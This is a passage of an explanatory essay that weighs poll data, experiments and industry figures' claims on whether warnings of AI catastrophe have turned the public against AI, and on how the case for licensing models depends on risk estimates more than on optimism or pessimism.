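Experiments are better evidence than timing, because researchers can randomly choose who sees a warning. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that people who had just read five alarming headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. So warnings change people's beliefs, at least briefly, but that change doesn't necessarily lead them to vote against a data center.

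Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilize the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger with their own lives. Concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health, a claim they tested on 1,063 people.

If they are right, the critics have a better case against predictions of unemployment than against predictions of extinction. Amodei made the best-known prediction of unemployment in 2025, when he said AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. But in a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024, 64 percent of Americans already expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

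### 83 percent in China, 39 percent in the United States

At Davos, Sacks supported his argument by saying that 83 percent of people in China see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Both figures appear in *Public Opinion* (2025), a chapter of a yearly report from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). The polling company Ipsos collected the data in April and May 2024 by asking about 23,700 adults in 32 countries whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks".

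Ipsos has asked the same question since 2022. Malay Mail (2026) reported the latest results in June.

| Ipsos survey | China | United States | All countries surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 78% | 35% | 52% |
| 2024 | 83% | 39% | 55% |
| 2026 | 85% | 38% | 55% |

The gap is large, but it was already 43 points in the first survey, which Ipsos carried out before ChatGPT existed. Between 2022 and 2024, many leading AI scientists and executives publicly compared the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war. Over the same period, optimism rose by 4 points in the United States, 8 in Britain and Canada, and 10 in Germany and France. Optimism might have risen further without the warnings, but these figures don't show that the warnings frightened the public off AI.

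In Ipsos's 2025 survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, 59 percent saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026). The drop to 55 percent a year later may mean little, because Ipsos changes its list of countries.

Many differences between China and the United States could explain the gap. The Chinese government promotes AI heavily, and some people there may hesitate to criticize it to a pollster. Online surveys can also overrepresent young, urban and educated people in emerging economies. In the 2025 survey, 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in that comparison, where the average was 54 percent.

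Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* notes that people in Canada, Australia and Britain are also more nervous and less excited about AI than people elsewhere. Sacks would expect this if English-language warnings were responsible, because people in all these countries can follow the same podcasts and newspapers. But in 2024 only 36 percent of people in the Netherlands were optimistic about AI, an even smaller share than in the United States. Americans are also wary of technology that comes without warnings of catastrophe. Sixty-one percent fear self-driving cars, even though the companies that run them advertise them as safer than human drivers.

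China's example is awkward for Sacks in another way, because its stricter labeling rules evidently haven't stopped people there from being optimistic.

### Distrust and unkept promises

Amodei attributed the public's hostility to long-standing distrust, but he also accepted some blame. In a passage quoted by Willison, he wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is their failure, so far, to keep their promises to make the world better. He thought that most people now find a promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive, and that only "actually curing cancer" would win them over.

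Amodei also denied that his message had been mostly negative. He pointed to *Machines of Loving Grace*, his long essay on how AI could transform the world for the better, and complained that social media clips feature his gloomiest remarks, according to Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. He argued that honesty about risks is at least as good for a company's credibility as ignoring them.

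The figures on trust in government fit Amodei's explanation, but distrust and warnings are not really rival causes, because warnings can create distrust. Sam Altman complained in August that many people building AI had been talking about a 25 percent chance of destroying the world and racing ahead anyway. Anyone who believes these people has a good reason to distrust the industry, even if he trusted it before.

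Optimistic claims about AI can frighten people too. Transformer reported that Anthropic planned to tell investors its products had a potential market of more than $30 trillion, a figure based on all the paid work its models might take over. Investors may like that number, but a paralegal who reads it learns that the market includes her salary, which gives her a reason to be hostile even if Anthropic never mentions extinction again.

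### Data centers and state laws

Public opposition holds up construction. A report cited by a House committee estimated that opposition campaigns had delayed or obstructed about $45.8 billion of data center projects in Virginia alone. The investment firm Kimmeridge thinks up to half of all proposed projects could face delay or cancellation, though it blames infrastructure constraints as well as the backlash. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, celebrated the halting of 1,800 projects.

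It is not clear that warnings of catastrophe have anything to do with the opposition to data centers. Opponents mostly complain about electricity prices, the power grid and companies that get rich at their neighbors' expense. The opposition also crosses party lines. Jim Prosser, a communications consultant in Silicon Valley, told Axios that if Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, agree on something, it is "probably not a mass delusion". Republicans are friendlier to data centers than Democrats, but they too are more likely to oppose construction than support it, according to Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*.

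Some people in the industry prefer to blame China for the backlash. The investor Kevin O'Leary called China's role "an irrefutable fact", Fortune (2026) reported. In August, the social media company X identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200, or 0.1 percent, had posted about data centers and energy. Those posts were about utility bills and greedy operators, which suggests that the propagandists thought people cared more about their bills than about extinction.

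The people who worry about AI catastrophe are often not the ones who fight data centers. Masley, for example, is a blogger who is very worried about advanced AI, but he is best known for rebutting exaggerated claims about the environmental damage data centers do. He doubts that the backlash against data centers will do much for safety on its own.

Warnings are more clearly connected to laws. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risks, and legislators would be very unlikely to have done so if nobody had warned of those risks. But Sacks's 1,200 laws were hypothetical, and these three mainly require disclosure. The public would accept more regulation. In a 2025 survey across all 50 states, 41 percent of Americans feared that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27 percent that it would go too far, while about a third were unsure. Whether such laws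 are bad depends on what they prevent and the burdens they impose, not on public opinion.

### Adoption, investment and China

In a Quinnipiac poll, more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes, even as their use of it kept climbing. Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026) reports that private investment in generative AI in the United States far exceeded the combined total for China and Europe, although that comparison leaves out much of the Chinese government's spending. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled to $96.2 billion this summer.

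These figures don't refute Huang, because adoption and investment might have grown faster without the pessimism. His best evidence would be a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. More than 80 percent of employees in China and India said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of North America and Europe, where people also trusted it less. Distrust may well slow adoption, but using a tool may also lead people to trust it. Wall Street banks have also begun to cite political opposition as a risk to the whole AI sector.

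Huang's claim about safety is the most interesting, since it would mean that warnings defeat their own purpose, but it has the least evidence behind it. If a warning scares off $1 billion of investment in a company that spends 5 percent of its money on safety, safety work loses $50 million. If the same warning persuades a company with a $10 billion budget to raise its safety spending from 5 to 6 percent, safety work gains $100 million. Such gains do happen, as when OpenAI began monitoring its models more closely after the break-in at Hugging Face, but nobody has measured how much safety work loses when warnings scare off investment.

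Whether the United States then falls behind China depends on how long the delays are and how big its lead is. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that, among Americans who pick a side, three times as many think China is already ahead in developing AI as think the United States is. Those who pick China are probably wrong about the best models, which are still American, but the lead over publicly available models is only a few months. If it is four months, a dispute that delays the next American model by two months would halve it, while one that just moves a data center from Virginia to Ohio may not shorten it at all.

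### The opposite complaint

Other critics think talk of catastrophe does harm by drawing attention away from what AI is already doing. In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes this and makes a similar complaint on behalf of poorer countries, where misinformation has already done damage.

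Huang dislikes these headlines because he fears they will bring too much regulation, while these critics fear that regulators will overlook people who are suffering now. Transformer describes police officers who used a network of license-plate cameras to track and harass their ex-girlfriends. A license based on testing whether a model can help make a virus would not help those women, or a customer service worker who loses her job to a chatbot.

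Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the complaint that talk of existential risks distracts from immediate ones in three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

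People who read about catastrophe mostly did not worry less about immediate harms, which counts against the claim that catastrophe distracts from them. In the first experiment, they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms than the control group did, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. One result from the second experiment favored the critics, as readers of the doomsday headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after a correction for the large number of comparisons, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. There, people in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

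Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers worry less about other things. They didn't study the effect of years of such headlines, or the effect on editors and legislators, so the complaint about legislators remains open. If a Senate committee has 20 days for hearings on AI and spends 15 on biological weapons, it has five left for everything else, even if every senator is as worried about job losses as before. But without the fear of catastrophe, it might have held only three days of hearings in all.

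### Who gains from optimism

In January Huang said that chief executives who ask for regulation are "deeply conflicted" because they are "advocating for themselves". As Nvidia's chief executive, he has a commercial interest too. Nvidia supplies both Anthropic and OpenAI, and has won permission from the Trump administration to sell some chips in China again. If pessimism about AI reduced Nvidia's sales by 1 percent, the company would lose almost $1 billion in revenue a quarter.

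Baker runs the investments of Atreides Management, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?*, and Sacks is also an investor. People who hold AI shares lose money when the public turns against the industry. X blames Chinese accounts for some of the opposition to data centers, and its owner, Elon Musk, needs data centers for his own AI business. Amodei has an obvious interest in denying that he caused the backlash. The critics who call the warnings a distraction have less money at stake, but academics who study bias compete for grants and attention with those who study catastrophe.

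Huang's word should therefore count for no more than Amodei's, and neither man has published data that would show what the warnings did.

### Expecting the best and still wanting a license

People can support precautionary policies because they think things might go badly, without being pessimists who think things probably will. Homeowners buy fire insurance even though they usually expect that their houses won't burn down. Amodei predicts enormous benefits from AI and also wants the government to be able to block a model.

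The earlier example shows that the two have little to do with each other. Suppose again that a harmful release would do $100 billion in damage and a one-month review would cost $540 million in delayed sales.

| | Chance that a release causes the harm | Share of harmful releases that review stops | Expected benefit of review | Worth a month's delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist who trusts the reviewers | 2% | 50% | $1 billion | Yes |
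| Optimist who sees almost no danger | 0.1% | 50% | $50 million | No |
| Pessimist who thinks reviewers are useless | 20% | 1% | $200 million | No |

The first optimist sees only a 2 percent chance that any given model will do such harm, but she still wants it reviewed. The pessimist in the last row thinks the harm is ten times as likely but opposes the review, perhaps because he would rather spend the money on vaccines.

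*Big bang, low bar*, a paper on risk assessment that answers the *Nature* editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Huang asked policymakers not to restrict AI over scenarios that have not materialized. That is reasonable advice for flaws that engineers can patch afterward, but restrictions adopted after an engineered epidemic would come too late to prevent it. Taken alone, though, the paper's principle could justify any restriction if someone imagined a big enough disaster, so officials also need to ask how plausible the disaster is and what drawbacks the restriction would have.

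The pessimism critique belongs in that last calculation. If licensing made people so nervous that they turned down useful medical or educational tools, their losses would be part of its cost. An extra $1 billion per model would be enough to change the first optimist's mind. But a license might also reassure people, as certification presumably does for airline passengers, especially since more Americans fear too little regulation than too much. Only 31 percent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI, though, so licensing could either calm the public or alarm it.
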